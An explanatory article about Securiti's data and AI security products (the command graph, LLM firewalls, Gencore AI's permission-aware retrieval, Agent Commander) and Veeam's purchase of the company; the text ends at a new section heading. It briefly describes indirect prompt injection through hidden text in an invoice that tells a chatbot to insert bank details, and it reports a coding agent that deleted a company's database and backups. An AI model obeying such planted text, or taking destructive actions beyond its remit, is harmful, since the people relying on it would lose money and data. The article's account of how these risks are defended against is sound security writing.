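# Securiti's AI governance and security products for generative AI

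## The company, its products and the risks they address

Securiti is a data security company in San Jose, California. It sells software that large organisations use to find their sensitive data, control who can read it and govern how artificial intelligence (AI) systems use it. Rehan Jalil, an engineer who had founded and sold two technology companies, started it as a privacy compliance business. Its products for generative AI date from 2024. AI Security & Governance catalogues an organisation's AI models, Gencore AI connects company data to AI models, and a set of firewalls inspects the text entering and leaving the models. Veeam Software, which makes backup and recovery software, bought Securiti in December 2025. Most public descriptions of the products come from the two companies and their business partners.

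### A chatbot and a salary file

CyberScoop named leaks in which an AI system gives employees data they have no right to see among the concerns behind Veeam's purchase of Securiti. For example, a sales representative might ask her employer's internal chatbot what people in her department earn, and the chatbot could reply with names and figures from a payroll spreadsheet she has no permission to open.

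The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. An LLM from an outside supplier contains nothing about this employer's payroll, so the chatbot's developers used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the LLM along with the question. They copied the company's files, split them into passages and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They stored the embeddings in a vector database, which returns those closest to a query. When the sales representative typed her question, the software turned it into an embedding too, and the closest passages came from the payroll spreadsheet.

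The mistake was copying the spreadsheet without its entitlements, the permissions in the original file system that let particular users read a particular file or record. The copying program ran under an account that could read everything, and the vector database then ranked passages by closeness of meaning alone, so the LLM received the salaries as ordinary background for its answer. The developers could have avoided the leak by copying the entitlements with the text and filtering each search against them, which is one of the jobs Securiti built Gencore AI to do.

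Even with correct entitlements, the chatbot would still be open to prompt injection, which is text written to make an LLM disregard its intended instructions. A user can type such text directly, or it can arrive inside a retrieved document, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line in white type telling the chatbot to add bank details to its next answer. A permission check would not catch this if the employee who asked about the invoice is allowed to read it. Securiti's LLM firewalls look for this kind of text in prompts, retrieved documents and answers.

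The sales department might also have built the chatbot itself, on a trial account, without telling anyone. This would be shadow AI, which means AI models, applications or agents used in an organisation without its approval or knowledge. Security staff cannot check the permissions of a chatbot they don't know about, so the first item in Securiti's catalogue is a search for unknown models. AI agents pose a greater risk because they are systems in which an LLM takes actions as well as producing text. An agent with the copying program's wide permissions could overwrite the payroll spreadsheet as easily as quote from it.

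### From privacy requests to AI models

Securiti began with the narrower problem of helping companies answer consumers who asked about their personal data, as California's Consumer Privacy Act would require from 1 January 2020. According to Mayfield, the venture capital firm that led Securiti's first funding round, this was difficult because one person's data might be spread across hundreds or thousands of internal and outside systems. Securiti's first product, Privaci.ai, used machine learning to find that data. Mayfield, which had an interest in the product's success, wrote that the software cut the time for answering a request from weeks to hours.

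Securiti's company profile gives 2019 as its founding year, while ITPro's *Veeam snaps up DSPM specialist Securiti AI for $1.73 billion* and investor Workday Ventures' page *Securiti* give 2018. The earlier year is more likely, because SiliconANGLE's *Mayfield-backed Securiti.ai exits stealth to help enterprises meet privacy regulations* (2019) mentions an interview that Jalil gave in late 2018, when the start-up existed but had not yet announced itself. Securiti came out of stealth on 8 August 2019, with $31 million in funding and a team of 130.

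Jalil ran the cloud security business at Symantec, a large security software company, until 2018. Before that he founded WiChorus, which made network equipment, and Elastica, a cloud security company that became part of Symantec. He was Securiti's chief executive until the sale and then joined Veeam as President of Security and AI. He has since moved up. Purdue University's alumni profile *Rehan Jalil* gives his title as President of Products and Technology, and Veeam (2026) listed him as "CPO" for an October 2026 event. Securiti's company profile still has the older title.

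By September 2021, Securiti described its field as data protection, privacy and governance across several clouds (Securiti, 2021). Software that can find a consumer's records can also find other sensitive data, which led the company into data security posture management (DSPM). DSPM software finds sensitive data across an organisation's systems and shows who can access it and how it is protected. According to Securiti, its version locates data stores, including ones the security staff had lost track of, then classifies and labels their contents and reports which users and roles have access.

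Those records were useful as soon as customers began connecting LLMs to their files. Eric Andrews, then Securiti's vice president of marketing, gave IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, the example of a database of sensitive financial information that no AI model should read. To enforce such a rule, a company has to know which database holds the information and which models connect to it. Securiti's customers already knew which database it was, but Andrews acknowledged that the software now also had to discover the models, which developers might be setting up without telling anyone.

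### The command graph

A knowledge graph, which stores items and named links between them, connects the two halves. Securiti sold it as the Data Command Graph until May 2026 and has sold it as the DataAI Command Graph since then. SiliconANGLE's *Veeam to acquire Securiti for $1.7B+ to accelerate safe AI at scale* (2025), by the industry analyst Zeus Kerravala, sorts the items into files, tables and columns; users and their roles; AI models and agents; and legal requirements.

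The payroll case makes a small graph. It has one file (the payroll spreadsheet), two users (Peter in payroll and Sara in sales), one chatbot and one model, which an outside supplier hosts. Peter has permission to read the file and Sara does not. Both may use the chatbot. The chatbot retrieves passages from the file and sends them to the model. A label on the file records that it contains salaries. An administrator can then put several questions to the graph:

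| Question | Links to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who may open the file? | File to permitted readers | Peter |
| Who can get at its contents through the chatbot? | File to chatbot to chatbot users | Peter and Sara |
| Who can get at them without permission? | Second result minus the first | Sara |
| Which models receive salary data? | Salary label to file to chatbot to model | The supplier's model |
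| What would a breach at the supplier expose? | Model to chatbot to file to label | Salaries |

An ordinary access list is enough to answer the first question. Answering the third requires connecting information that is usually kept in separate tools, with the file permissions in one and the chatbot's data sources in another. This is the main argument for putting them in a single graph.

In *Why Data Context Matters*, Girdhar, a senior director for data security products at Securiti, imagines an unencrypted customer database that holds credit card details and data about residents of the European Union. A data science team in Singapore can read the database and feeds it into a generative AI application. A report that the database contains card numbers would alarm few people, since customer databases often do. Only someone who saw the readers' location, the customers' origin and the link to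 the AI application together would notice a probable breach of European law on transferring data abroad. Girdhar adds that users can question the graph in ordinary language and get a reply within seconds, but he offers no test of this claim.

Securiti's software fills the graph by scanning a customer's systems. *How can you trust AI agents?* (Mellor, 2026) gives the example of everything a customer keeps on Amazon's cloud service. Veeam counts more than 300 connectors, the pieces of software that read from particular systems. The graph leaves out any system that no connector reaches. If the scan misses Sara's chatbot, for example, the third question in the table returns nobody, and an administrator could mistake that for good news. If Peter moves out of payroll, the graph is wrong until the next scan picks up the change. Neither Girdhar nor Veeam's launch announcement for the renamed graph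 states how often the graph updates or how often its classifier mislabels a file.

Even a complete and current graph would only show the leak, and stopping it would require changing the chatbot's permissions or adding a filter between the vector database and the LLM.

### Three launches in 2024

Securiti released its AI products over nine months. On 7 February 2024 it released AI Security & Governance, which finds AI models, rates their risks, maps the data that flows into them and applies controls. The company built it inside the Data Command Center, its existing platform for privacy and security tools.

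The LLM firewalls followed on 30 April. An LLM firewall is software that inspects text going into or out of an LLM and can redact it, block it or end the session. SecurityInfoWatch's *Securiti AI launches context-aware LLM firewalls to secure genAI applications* (2024) reprints the company's announcement, which presents the firewalls as part of AI Security & Governance. The announcement calls them "context-aware" because they take the customer's definitions of sensitive data, user entitlements and masking rules from the command graph. A firewall without that information could recognise a salary figure in an answer but could not tell whether Peter or Sara should see it.

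Securiti launched Gencore AI on 29 October. Securiti (2024) listed four uses for it: building AI assistants that search company data, loading data into vector databases, cleaning data for training models, and protecting conversations with the LLM firewall. The firewall was therefore part of two products.

### Why a backup company bought Securiti

Veeam announced on 21 October 2025 that it would buy Securiti for $1.725 billion, and it completed the purchase on 11 December (Veeam, 2025). Bloomberg's *Insight-Owned Veeam to Acquire Securiti AI for $1.7 Billion* (2025) reported that Veeam would pay in cash and stock. Based on Kerravala's figures, the price was about three times Securiti's last valuation of $575 million. About 600 employees moved to Veeam.

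Veeam's business was backing up customers' data and restoring it after a ransomware attack or a failure. Its chief executive, Anand Eswaran, told Kerravala that he wanted one graph covering both "primary" data, which is in live use, and "secondary" data, which sits in backups. The benefit is clearest with AI agents. If an agent wrongly alters forty records in a database of millions, restoring last night's backup would also erase a day of legitimate work. To restore only those forty records, an administrator needs a list of what the agent changed as well as an old copy. Veeam had the old copies and expected Securiti's graph to help supply the list. Agent Commander, which the combined company launched in February 2026, was the first product to join the two.

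Kerravala, an analyst, thought there was also a financial motive. Veeam is private but may go public, and he argued that investors would value an "AI security" business more highly than a backup business. Eswaran had given no date for a public offering.

Veeam's statistics on the need for the purchase deserve some caution. Its October announcement, *A New Era for Accelerating Safe AI at Scale* (2025), cited unnamed industry studies in which 80 to 90% of AI projects fail, "many due to data issues". Seven weeks later, when Veeam announced that the deal was complete, Eswaran said that nearly 90% of companies' AI initiatives fail because their data cannot be trusted. He was now attributing all of the failures to data, not just many of them, and Veeam cited no new study in support.

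### The DataAI Command Platform and the new names

On 12 May 2026 Veeam (2026) launched the DataAI Command Platform, which combines Securiti's technology with its own. The platform's command graph underlies five other parts, which handle security, governance, compliance, privacy and the selective restoring of damaged data. Each part's name begins with "DataAI", as in DataAI Governance. The main technical change is that the graph now covers backups as well as live systems. Rick Vanover, Veeam's vice president of product strategy, called the platform "an evolution and a unification" of existing technology in ChannelE2E's *Veeam’s new DataAI Command Platform connects data, access, identities, and AI*. According to that article, the platform would become generally available through Veeam's resellers early in the third quarter of 2026, whereas SiliconANGLE's *Veeam’s big pivot on display at VeeamON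 2026* (2026) described it as available immediately.

Veeam promoted the launch with the claim that AI agents outnumber human employees by 82 to 1. SiliconANGLE's report equates these agents with more than 250,000 "non-human identities" per organisation. That term usually includes the accounts and keys of conventional software, so the ratio may well count many things that are not AI agents.

Veeam also argues that DataAI Governance can stop unknown agents, because it applies controls where the data is stored rather than to each agent. This would work against an agent that has no permission to read the payroll spreadsheet. It would do less about the chatbot in the opening case, because the program that copied the salaries into the chatbot's vector database had permission to read them, and the original file's protection doesn't cover the copy.

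Before the sale Veeam promised to keep offering the Data Command Center, and most of Securiti's products have survived under the same or similar names. Securiti's *Your DataAI Command Platform*, which lists what the company sells, gave these names in December 2026:

| Original name | Name in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data Command Center | DataAI Command Platform |
| Data Command Graph | DataAI Command Graph |
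| AI Security & Governance | AI Security & Governance |
| LLM Firewall | Context-aware LLM Firewalls |
| Gencore AI, for building assistants | Safe Enterprise AI Copilot |
| Gencore AI, for loading vector databases | Data Vectorization and Ingestion |
| Gencore AI, for preparing training data | Data Curation and Sanitization for AI |

Gencore AI has changed the most. Its functions remain on the list as separate modules, but its name appears there only in the title of a video. The list does not link the modules to Gencore AI, so the matches in the last three rows are based on similarities between the old and new descriptions. Securiti's own name also remains in use. The menu on Veeam's website, as shown with Tellez's *What's New in Veeam Data Platform v13.2* (2026), includes "DSPM (Securiti AI)".

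## Finding AI models and agents and rating their risks

AI Security & Governance starts with a search for AI models, and its other steps depend on what the search finds. Securiti's *AI Security & Governance* (2024), a one-page summary for buyers, numbers five steps, each of which can miss something:

| Step | Input | Output | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discover models | Access to cloud accounts and private servers; answers about other tools | A catalogue of models | Tools outside those accounts that nobody declares |
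| 2. Rate their risks | Catalogue entries and descriptions of each model | A rating, such as high or low risk | Harm that depends on how the company uses the model |
| 3. Map them to data and vendors | The catalogue; records of sensitive data and suppliers | Links from each model to its data, suppliers and legal duties | Data that employees paste in by hand |
| 4. Apply controls | The map and the company's rules | Blocked access, masked data, inspected prompts | Unfair results from data the model may read |
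| 5. Check compliance | Records from the other steps; a library of regulations | Reports and completed assessments | Whether the system works as the records describe |

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 job applications a month. A developer in the recruitment team sets up an LLM in the company's Amazon cloud account and writes a tool that reads each CV and gives the applicant a score out of 100. Recruiters then interview the 50 applicants with the highest scores.

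### Scans and questionnaires

A scan should find the retailer's model because it runs in the retailer's own cloud account. On its product page, *AI Security & Governance*, Securiti promises automatic discovery only for public clouds such as Amazon's. For online software from outside suppliers (software as a service, or SaaS) and internal projects, it promises to "collect" details. In its training course on the product, Securiti explains that customers do this through "dedicated assessments", which in practice usually means questionnaires. It also recommends "various scanning approaches" for a company's private servers but doesn't describe them.

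If the retailer had bought the same tool from a recruitment software company, the model would run in the supplier's account, which the retailer's scan can't reach. It would enter the catalogue only if someone declared it. The entry would go out of date if the supplier changed models without telling its customers.

Both methods would miss some shadow AI. A recruiter might paste CVs into a chatbot through a personal account, or run a small model on a laptop. A supplier might add an AI feature to approved software after the retailer filed the questionnaire. Securiti was fairly careful about this in its February 2024 launch announcement, offering to discover shadow AI "in enterprise cloud environments". Its product page now offers "full visibility, including shadow AI", but doesn't describe a way to find undeclared tools outside a customer's accounts.

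Two surveys suggest that the gap matters. In a 2025 survey of 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers, reported in CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1*, 47% said their organisations could not secure shadow AI. Veeam's *EMEA Organizations Facing a Shadow Agent Crisis* reports that 67% of organisations surveyed had employees creating AI workflows that IT staff could not fully track. Both companies sell security software and benefit from high numbers, but a questionnaire would tend to miss the kind of workflows in Veeam's survey.

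### Ratings without a published method

Securiti's product page lists five risks for each model: toxicity (abusive or offensive output), bias, efficiency, copyright and disinformation. Securiti's *AI Risk Assessment*, a page of its training material, leaves out disinformation, adds maliciousness and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), and explains efficiency as energy use and running time. The ratings come from model cards, documents that describe a model's intended use, limitations and ethical issues. The cards contain "predefined risk evaluations", so a model can have a rating before the customer has built anything with it. Customers use the ratings to decide which models to approve, which to block and which need extra safeguards.

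Securiti doesn't say who ran the evaluations behind the scores, what test questions they used, or how a bias result and an energy figure combine into a rating of high or low. So a buyer can't tell whether two models with the same rating were given the same test.

More is known about how Securiti scores risks to data. *GigaOm Radar for Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) v3* (Stringfellow, 2026), a product comparison by the analyst firm GigaOm, reports that the software can estimate the cost of a breach from the number of records exposed and the average cost per record. For example, 10,000 applicants' records at $150 each would give an estimate of $1.5 million. A customer who thinks $150 is too high can change it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a bias rating.

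Even a reliable rating would describe the model and not the retailer's tool. If the developer had instructed the model to prefer applicants with unbroken employment, the tool would give lower scores to people who had taken time off to raise children, but the model's bias rating would stay the same.

Mapping would link the model to the folder of CVs, to Amazon as the supplier and to the privacy laws that protect the applicants. It might also show that the folder contains medical notes from candidates who asked for adjustments at interview. The retailer could then stop the model from reading those notes and mask dates of birth in the CVs. But the tool could still mark down older applicants, because it could estimate their age from the year they graduated.

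### The EU AI Act looks at the use

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The retailer's tool is therefore high-risk whichever model it uses.

The Act exempts some tools that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, if they don't profile people. A tool that only converts the same CVs to a standard layout could be exempt. The two tools might look identical in Securiti's command graph, with the same model, folder and supplier, so someone has to record what each one is for to classify them correctly.

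How a model is used can also change who is responsible for it. Suppose the retailer had approved a general chatbot for writing emails, and its recruiters then began using it to rank job applicants. The retailer could become the "provider" of a high-risk system, with duties that normally fall on the developer, even though the catalogue would show no new model.

In 2024, Securiti promised to classify AI models under global regulations. Its product page now refers to AI systems, which is closer to the Act's approach, but does not explain how the software obtains a system's purpose. The software covered just over twenty regulations in 2024, and Veeam's May 2026 announcement puts the number at more than 100 regulatory frameworks.

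The retailer now has until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for recruitment tools. These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

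Securiti also checks customers against the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks ("govern"), records each system's purpose and the people it affects ("map"), tests and tracks the risks ("measure"), and acts on the most serious ones ("manage"). Securiti's catalogue would help the retailer most with mapping, but the retailer would have to test its own tool on CVs to measure the risks.

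### The Assessment Agent

In June 2026 Veeam (2026) announced three AI agents for privacy and governance staff. One manages consent, and another builds the forms people use to request their personal data. The third, the Assessment Agent, drafts compliance documents. According to Davison (2026), it analyses supporting evidence and writes the responses "with a single click". The agent handles conformity assessments, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act, and data protection impact assessments, which European privacy law requires before risky uses of personal data. It also handles questionnaires about suppliers' risks.

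Completing a form doesn't test the system. To check its tool for bias, the retailer could submit 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. If the scores consistently favoured some names, the tool would be discriminating. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems, but providers of recruitment tools carry out their own conformity assessments, with no outside examiner, so a well-written draft could hide the lack of a test.

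Cassandra Maldini, Veeam's head of product strategy for privacy and AI governance, argues in Davison's article that existing methods are failing. She says privacy professionals have been "quietly admitting" for ten years that they can't fully prove compliance with their own policies, and that they must now prove compliance for AI at a pace no manual programme can match. She wants compliance to be continuous, based on evidence and built into how organisations operate.

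Maldini is right about facts that change. If the developer replaces the model in March or gives the tool a folder of interview recordings, a form from January is wrong. An agent that works from current records could correct it sooner than an annual review. But those records would include fairness test results only if someone had run a test. The announcement gives no error rate for the agent's drafts and doesn't mention whether the agent warns users when test results are missing. Until Veeam provides that information, the agent looks more useful for keeping descriptions current than for showing that a system is safe or fair.

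### Agent Commander

An AI agent needs a fuller catalogue entry than a model because it can change files. Agent Commander, which Veeam announced in February 2026, is meant to provide that entry. According to Veeam's *Introducing Agent Commander*, the software discovers agents, lists their permissions and shows what sensitive data they can reach. Its command graph also records which files each agent reads, changes or deletes.

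Suppose the retailer replaces its scoring tool with an agent that files applications and writes to applicants. One afternoon the agent misreads an instruction, overwrites 40 CVs with summaries and deletes 12 others. An administrator could use the record to identify the 52 files and restore only those from the previous night's backup. Any notes recruiters had added that morning would be lost unless there was a more recent copy.

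Veeam describes this process for whole files. If the agent had altered 40 rows in a database of applicants, the retailer would need a record of changes to individual rows, which Veeam does not describe. The backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. Tech Observer's *AI agents break legacy security models, Veeam CEO warns at VeeamON* (2026) reports that Eswaran, Veeam's chief executive, described a coding agent that deleted a software firm's database and its backups in nine seconds.

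Restoring a backup can't undo some actions. If the agent had emailed rejections to 300 applicants, restoring the files would not unsend the emails. A backup also can't recover a payment or retrieve personal data that the agent has sent to another company.

In TechTarget's *Veeam releases Agent Commander to combat agentic AI risk*, IDC analyst Johnny Yu says companies without such tools usually restrict what data their agents can reach or make a person approve major actions. Yu considers this less effective because it limits what the agents can do. For emails and payments, though, prior approval is the better protection, since there is nothing to restore afterwards. Yu also points to Rubrik's Agent Rewind, a competing product that undoes agents' actions, which weakens Veeam's claim that only it can do so.

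It is unclear how much of Agent Commander customers can use. Help Net Security's *Veeam Agent Commander unifies AI risk detection, protection, and recovery* reported in February that the product would arrive in "a future release" of the Data Command Center, and Veeam's announcement used the same phrase. TechTarget reported that a private preview for selected customers would begin at the end of March in Veeam's backup service for Microsoft 365.

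In May, Veeam launched the wider DataAI Command Platform but only previewed its first two recovery products, one of them for Microsoft 365. The May announcement doesn't mention Agent Commander by name. Veeam's earlier announcement was in February, with a private preview planned for March. None of these announcements gives a date for a general release of the undo function.

### Where Veeam's agent figures come from

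In its May announcement, Veeam claimed that there are 82 AI agents for each employee and that 97% of those agents have excessive privileges, but it gave no source for either figure. Techzine (2026) repeated both figures and attributed them to Veeam.

The 82 almost certainly comes from CyberArk's 2025 survey, which found 82 machine identities (another name for non-human identities) for every human in the organisations it covered. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Predictions for Autonomous AI* (2025) instead presented the figure as a count of "autonomous agents". The company's longer report, *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, cites CyberArk's press release in its first footnote. According to Tech Observer, Eswaran used the ratio correctly at the May conference where Veeam launched the platform, applying it to non-human identities, including service accounts, keys, bots and AI agents.

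The 97% probably comes from Entro Security (2024), which sells tools for managing non-human identities and reported in September 2024 that 97% of them had excessive privileges. Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities* adds that the data came from millions of identities and secrets, such as passwords and keys, at companies of many sizes. However, Entro Security's *NHI Threats & Mitigation Part 2* gives the figure from its own report as 90%, and for access tokens only.

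Veeam seems to have combined two studies of machine identities and presented the result as a finding about AI agents. Neither study supports the claim that a typical company has 82 agents per employee. *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, a Help Net Security article on a 2026 survey, doesn't support it either, because it describes AI agents as a growing share of the 109 machine identities per human. Excess privileges are still a real problem for agents, but these figures don't measure how common it is.

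### What the GigaOm Radar assessed

Stringfellow's comparison of 25 DSPM products for GigaOm, published on 13 April 2026, is the main outside assessment of Securiti's software. Securiti had the highest average in all three groups of scores, with 4.8 out of 5 for key features, 4.7 for emerging features and 4.8 for business criteria such as cost and ease of management.

Stringfellow lists AI risk analysis as one of eight key features and defines it as identifying risks before a company deploys a model, tracking the data that flows to AI services, and managing models' access to sensitive data. Securiti received five stars for it, as did Cyera, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz. Securiti received four stars for managing non-human identities, where Stringfellow wanted more automation in handling passwords and keys.

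This definition covers parts of the discovery, mapping and control steps, but not whether a model's bias rating is accurate or whether the software classifies a CV tool correctly under the EU AI Act. Stringfellow did not score compliance reporting, which was an entry requirement that all 25 products met.

GigaOm describes a scoring process in which analysts send each vendor a questionnaire, hold a briefing, study public information and let the vendor correct factual errors. The process includes internal reviews but no hands-on testing, so the scores can show which features a product has and how they compare on paper, but not how many models a scan misses.

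GigaOm evaluates only products that are generally available when a project starts. The work takes about 17 weeks, so this project probably began in mid-December 2025. That is too early to include the newest products, since Veeam announced Agent Commander two months later and the Assessment Agent in June.

In a press release on 27 May, Veeam (2026) quoted Stringfellow as praising the "Securiti DataAI Command Platform". The matching sentence in his report refers to the Securiti Data Command Center, and the scores are for that older product. Veeam launched the DataAI platform a month after the report appeared.

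## How Gencore AI connects company data to a language model

Gencore AI loads a company's documents into a vector database along with their entitlements (access permissions), so that each answer should draw only on files the user may read. Suppose a bicycle maker builds a staff chatbot that can use a contract with a tyre supplier. The contract is stored on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, where Lena in purchasing can open it but Tom in the warehouse can't. The chatbot should therefore use the contract when answering Lena but not when answering Tom.

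### From the file to the vector database

Gencore AI first connects to SharePoint and reads the contract, along with the list of people who may open it. Administrators choose which files to include and, according to Securiti's *Data Vectorization and Ingestion*, can exclude content for quality, legal or ethical reasons. The bicycle maker might leave out expired contracts so that the chatbot doesn't quote an old price. The software can also remove duplicates and irrelevant files, according to Securiti's *Build Safe Enterprise AI*.

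The next step is to extract the text. Berkowitz and Gupta (2024), in *Navigating Unstructured Data*, write that the software captures each page's visual layout and converts scanned pages to text. Berkowitz was then Securiti's chief data officer and Gupta a marketing director. Layout matters here because the contract has a table listing the refund for each length of delay. If the extraction ran the columns together, the chatbot could quote the 30-day refund to someone asking about a 7-day delay.

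The software then removes or hides sensitive details. Masking hides all or part of a value, redaction deletes it, and anonymisation removes whatever identifies a person. Berkowitz and Gupta show a card number with all but the last four digits masked. In the tyre contract, the bicycle maker might mask the supplier's bank account number and its account manager's mobile number. Securiti does this before embedding, which is the right order because passages made from the original text would still contain both numbers.

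Finally, Gencore AI turns the passages into embeddings and loads them into a vector database of the customer's choice, along with their permissions and other metadata. Securiti calls these embeddings "permission-aware", but an embedding represents only meaning, so the permissions must be stored alongside it. The entry for one passage might hold the text, the embedding, the file's name and date, and the groups allowed to read the file.

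Securiti documents all of these steps in outline but gives much less detail about splitting the text into passages, which is general RAG practice. Berkowitz and Gupta mention that capturing the layout well improves the splitting, but Securiti doesn't publish how long the passages are or where the software divides them.

### Applying entitlements to the answer

Tom asks the chatbot how late a tyre delivery can be before the company gets money back. Gencore AI has to find the passages closest to his question, using only files he can open. In *GencoreAI by Securiti Makes Building Proprietary Data-Powered AI Safe and Easy*, Jalil told Enterprise AI World that, for example, a customer support worker's answer should not come from the chief financial officer's files.

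The LLM can't do this check itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that LLMs are not built to decide who may see which data, so the application has to pass the user's identity to the vector database and filter the results. Telling the LLM to keep the contract secret from Tom would be a poor substitute, since he might still get it to reveal the contract.

The passages whose source file a user may read are that user's permitted set. Suppose the chatbot gives its LLM five passages per question, and these are the five closest to Tom's:

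| Closeness | Source of the passage | In Tom's permitted set? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tyre contract, refunds | No |
| 2 | Tyre contract, delivery dates | No |
| 3 | Brake contract, refunds | No |
| 4 | Warehouse handbook, late deliveries | Yes |
| 5 | Purchasing team's meeting notes | No |

If the software filters after the search, it finds these five, discards four and gives the LLM only the handbook passage. If it filters before the search, it searches only the passages Tom is allowed to see and can return five of them, perhaps those ranked 4, 7, 9, 12 and 15 overall.

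If the permissions are correct, neither method gives the LLM a forbidden passage, so the methods differ mainly in the quality of the answer. Five passages are usually more useful than one, although the passage ranked 15 might have little to do with refunds. If the refund terms appear only in the contract, the chatbot should tell Tom that it can't find them, whichever method it uses.

Software that filters after the search can keep searching until it has enough passages the user may read. Oso's *The Right Approach to Authorization in RAG* describes a search that fetches ten results, discards eight, keeps two and then fetches the next ten. In a large system, this could mean going through hundreds or thousands of results. Oso sells authorisation software, but the same problem applies to any product that filters after the search. Filtering before the search avoids the repetition but requires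 an accurate record of everything the user may read. This can be difficult to maintain because, as AWS points out, one user may belong to hundreds of groups.

Securiti doesn't publish whether Gencore AI filters out data a user isn't allowed to see before the search or after it. SoftwareOne's *Safe Enterprise AI Copilots*, a reseller's product description, says the software respects entitlements both when it loads data and when someone uses it. Securiti's *Unstructured Data Governance* says enforcement happens "at AI prompt level". Both descriptions fit either method. Storing permissions with the embeddings would allow filtering before the search, but Securiti's retrieval firewall could also discard passages afterwards.

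Other companies have published more about how they enforce document permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes copying each document's permissions into fields of the search index, then filtering on users' fixed identity numbers when they ask a question. A buyer could check when Gencore AI filters by setting up a test user who can read a few low-ranked documents on a subject but none of the closest-matching passages. If the chatbot finds nothing when that user asks about the subject, it is probably filtering after a single search.

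### Permissions that are too broad or out of date

Gencore AI copies permissions from the source systems, including any set by mistake. Suppose Lena once shared the purchasing folder with the whole company for a meeting and forgot to undo it. Tom has been able to open the tyre contract ever since, but he never knew it was there. If he asks the chatbot an ordinary question about late tyres, it will bring up the contract, because the permission check will let it through.

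Securiti addresses this problem in its material on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, not Gencore AI. *Introducing Security for AI Copilots in SaaS Apps* calls such permissions "unintended entitlements" and treats them as the most complex data risk for companies using Copilot. In *Security for AI Copilots in SaaS*, Securiti offers to use the command graph to find risky combinations of files, users and permissions, then correct the access. Corrections in SharePoint would also help Gencore AI, which takes its permissions from there. The software could flag a contract that 900 employees can read, but someone in purchasing would still have to decide who should have access.

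Like the command graph, the copied permissions can be out of date between updates, and AWS warns that vector databases update only periodically. If Lena moves to marketing at 10 a.m. and the next update is at midnight, the chatbot could keep using the contract to answer her questions for 14 hours after SharePoint revoked her access.

According to SoftwareOne's description, Gencore AI will "automatically sync permissions with source system changes". Jalil goes further in *Accelerating Safe Enterprise AI with Gencore Sync & Databricks*, offering "real-time permissions validation". This would eliminate the 14-hour gap if it means checking Lena's access in SharePoint each time she types a question, but not if it means checking the copied permissions. Jalil doesn't explain which he means, and Securiti gives no maximum delay.

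A buyer might ask Securiti for the kind of detail that DataRobot, which also sells AI software, gives about its *ACL hydration*. DataRobot says it continuously polls source systems for permission changes. It names the two systems it supports, Google Drive and SharePoint, and the method it uses to track changes in each. Securiti claims to connect to many more systems, but some may report permission changes more slowly than others, so a single promise of automatic updates isn't very informative.

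### When masking removes the answer

Masking protects the bicycle maker against both of these problems, because a number that isn't in the database can't leak through a bad permission. But the chatbot also can't give the number to people who are allowed to see it. If the tyres don't arrive and Lena needs the account manager's mobile number, she can't get it from the chatbot, even though she could open the contract and read it there.

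Securiti describes masking as optional, and its *Data Curation and Sanitization for AI* says each company can set its own rules. The bicycle maker could mask bank details and keep business phone numbers. Berkowitz and Gupta also list tokenisation, which replaces a value with a stand-in. If the same account number always becomes the same stand-in, the chatbot can still match two invoices to the same account without revealing the number.

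None of this settles how to handle a fact in the contract that Lena needs but another user shouldn't see. The bicycle maker could keep two versions of the contract, or leave the fact in and mask it in answers to everyone but Lena. Securiti describes its masking as "dynamic", but doesn't say whether it can mask a loaded passage differently for different users.

### Cleaning data before training

A company can also use Gencore AI to prepare documents for training a model, which needs more caution than RAG. In RAG, the contract stays in a database, where the software can delete it or check whether Tom may read it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to fit the text, and those numbers don't record who may read it. If the model memorised the contract's prices, it could repeat them to Tom without retrieving the contract, so the software would have no file permission to check.

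Cleaning therefore has to come before training. Berkowitz and Gupta warn that sensitive information stays with a model "forever" once learned. That is slightly overstated, since developers could retrain an earlier version on cleaner data, but this is slow and expensive compared with deleting a passage from a database. To prepare data, Gencore AI labels files, redacts sensitive details, and checks that files are recent, relevant and from reliable sources. It also removes duplicates, which helps with privacy as well as quality because models are more likely to memorise repeated text.

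*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft paper, demonstrates attacks that extract confidential data from AI assistants by exploiting both training and RAG. It argues that companies need strict access control because defences such as cleaning prompts and filtering answers work only some of the time.

The same objection applies to redaction, which depends on a classifier finding every sensitive detail. If a company's training files contain 50,000 phone numbers and the classifier catches 99% of them, 500 will go into the model. The bicycle maker would be safer training only on documents that every user of the model may read, and using RAG for the contracts.

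### Tracing an answer to its files

Suppose the chatbot tells Tom that he must report a late delivery within 21 days, when the current handbook gives him 14. He needs to know which files the reply was based on. According to SoftwareOne's description, replies cite their source documents, so a citation to the 2022 handbook would explain the mistake. An administrator can remove the old handbook and then check where else it is stored, because Gencore AI records which files and embeddings are in each vector database.

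These are provenance records, which trace data from its source to its use. They can also show, for example, which systems feed a particular LLM and what a change to a vector database would affect, according to Jalil (2024) in *Our HPE partnership to help organizations build Safe Enterprise AI*. The records come from the command graph. Gupta, in *The Silent Killer of GenAI Success*, adds that the graph also covers how fresh files are, so the administrator could look for other old handbooks before anyone quotes them.

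Tom's citation doesn't prove that the 21 days came from the cited source. If the software takes citations from the search results, they show only what the LLM received, and the 21 days might have come from its training. If the LLM writes the citations itself, it can get them wrong. Securiti doesn't say how Gencore AI produces citations.

### NVIDIA, Databricks and HPE

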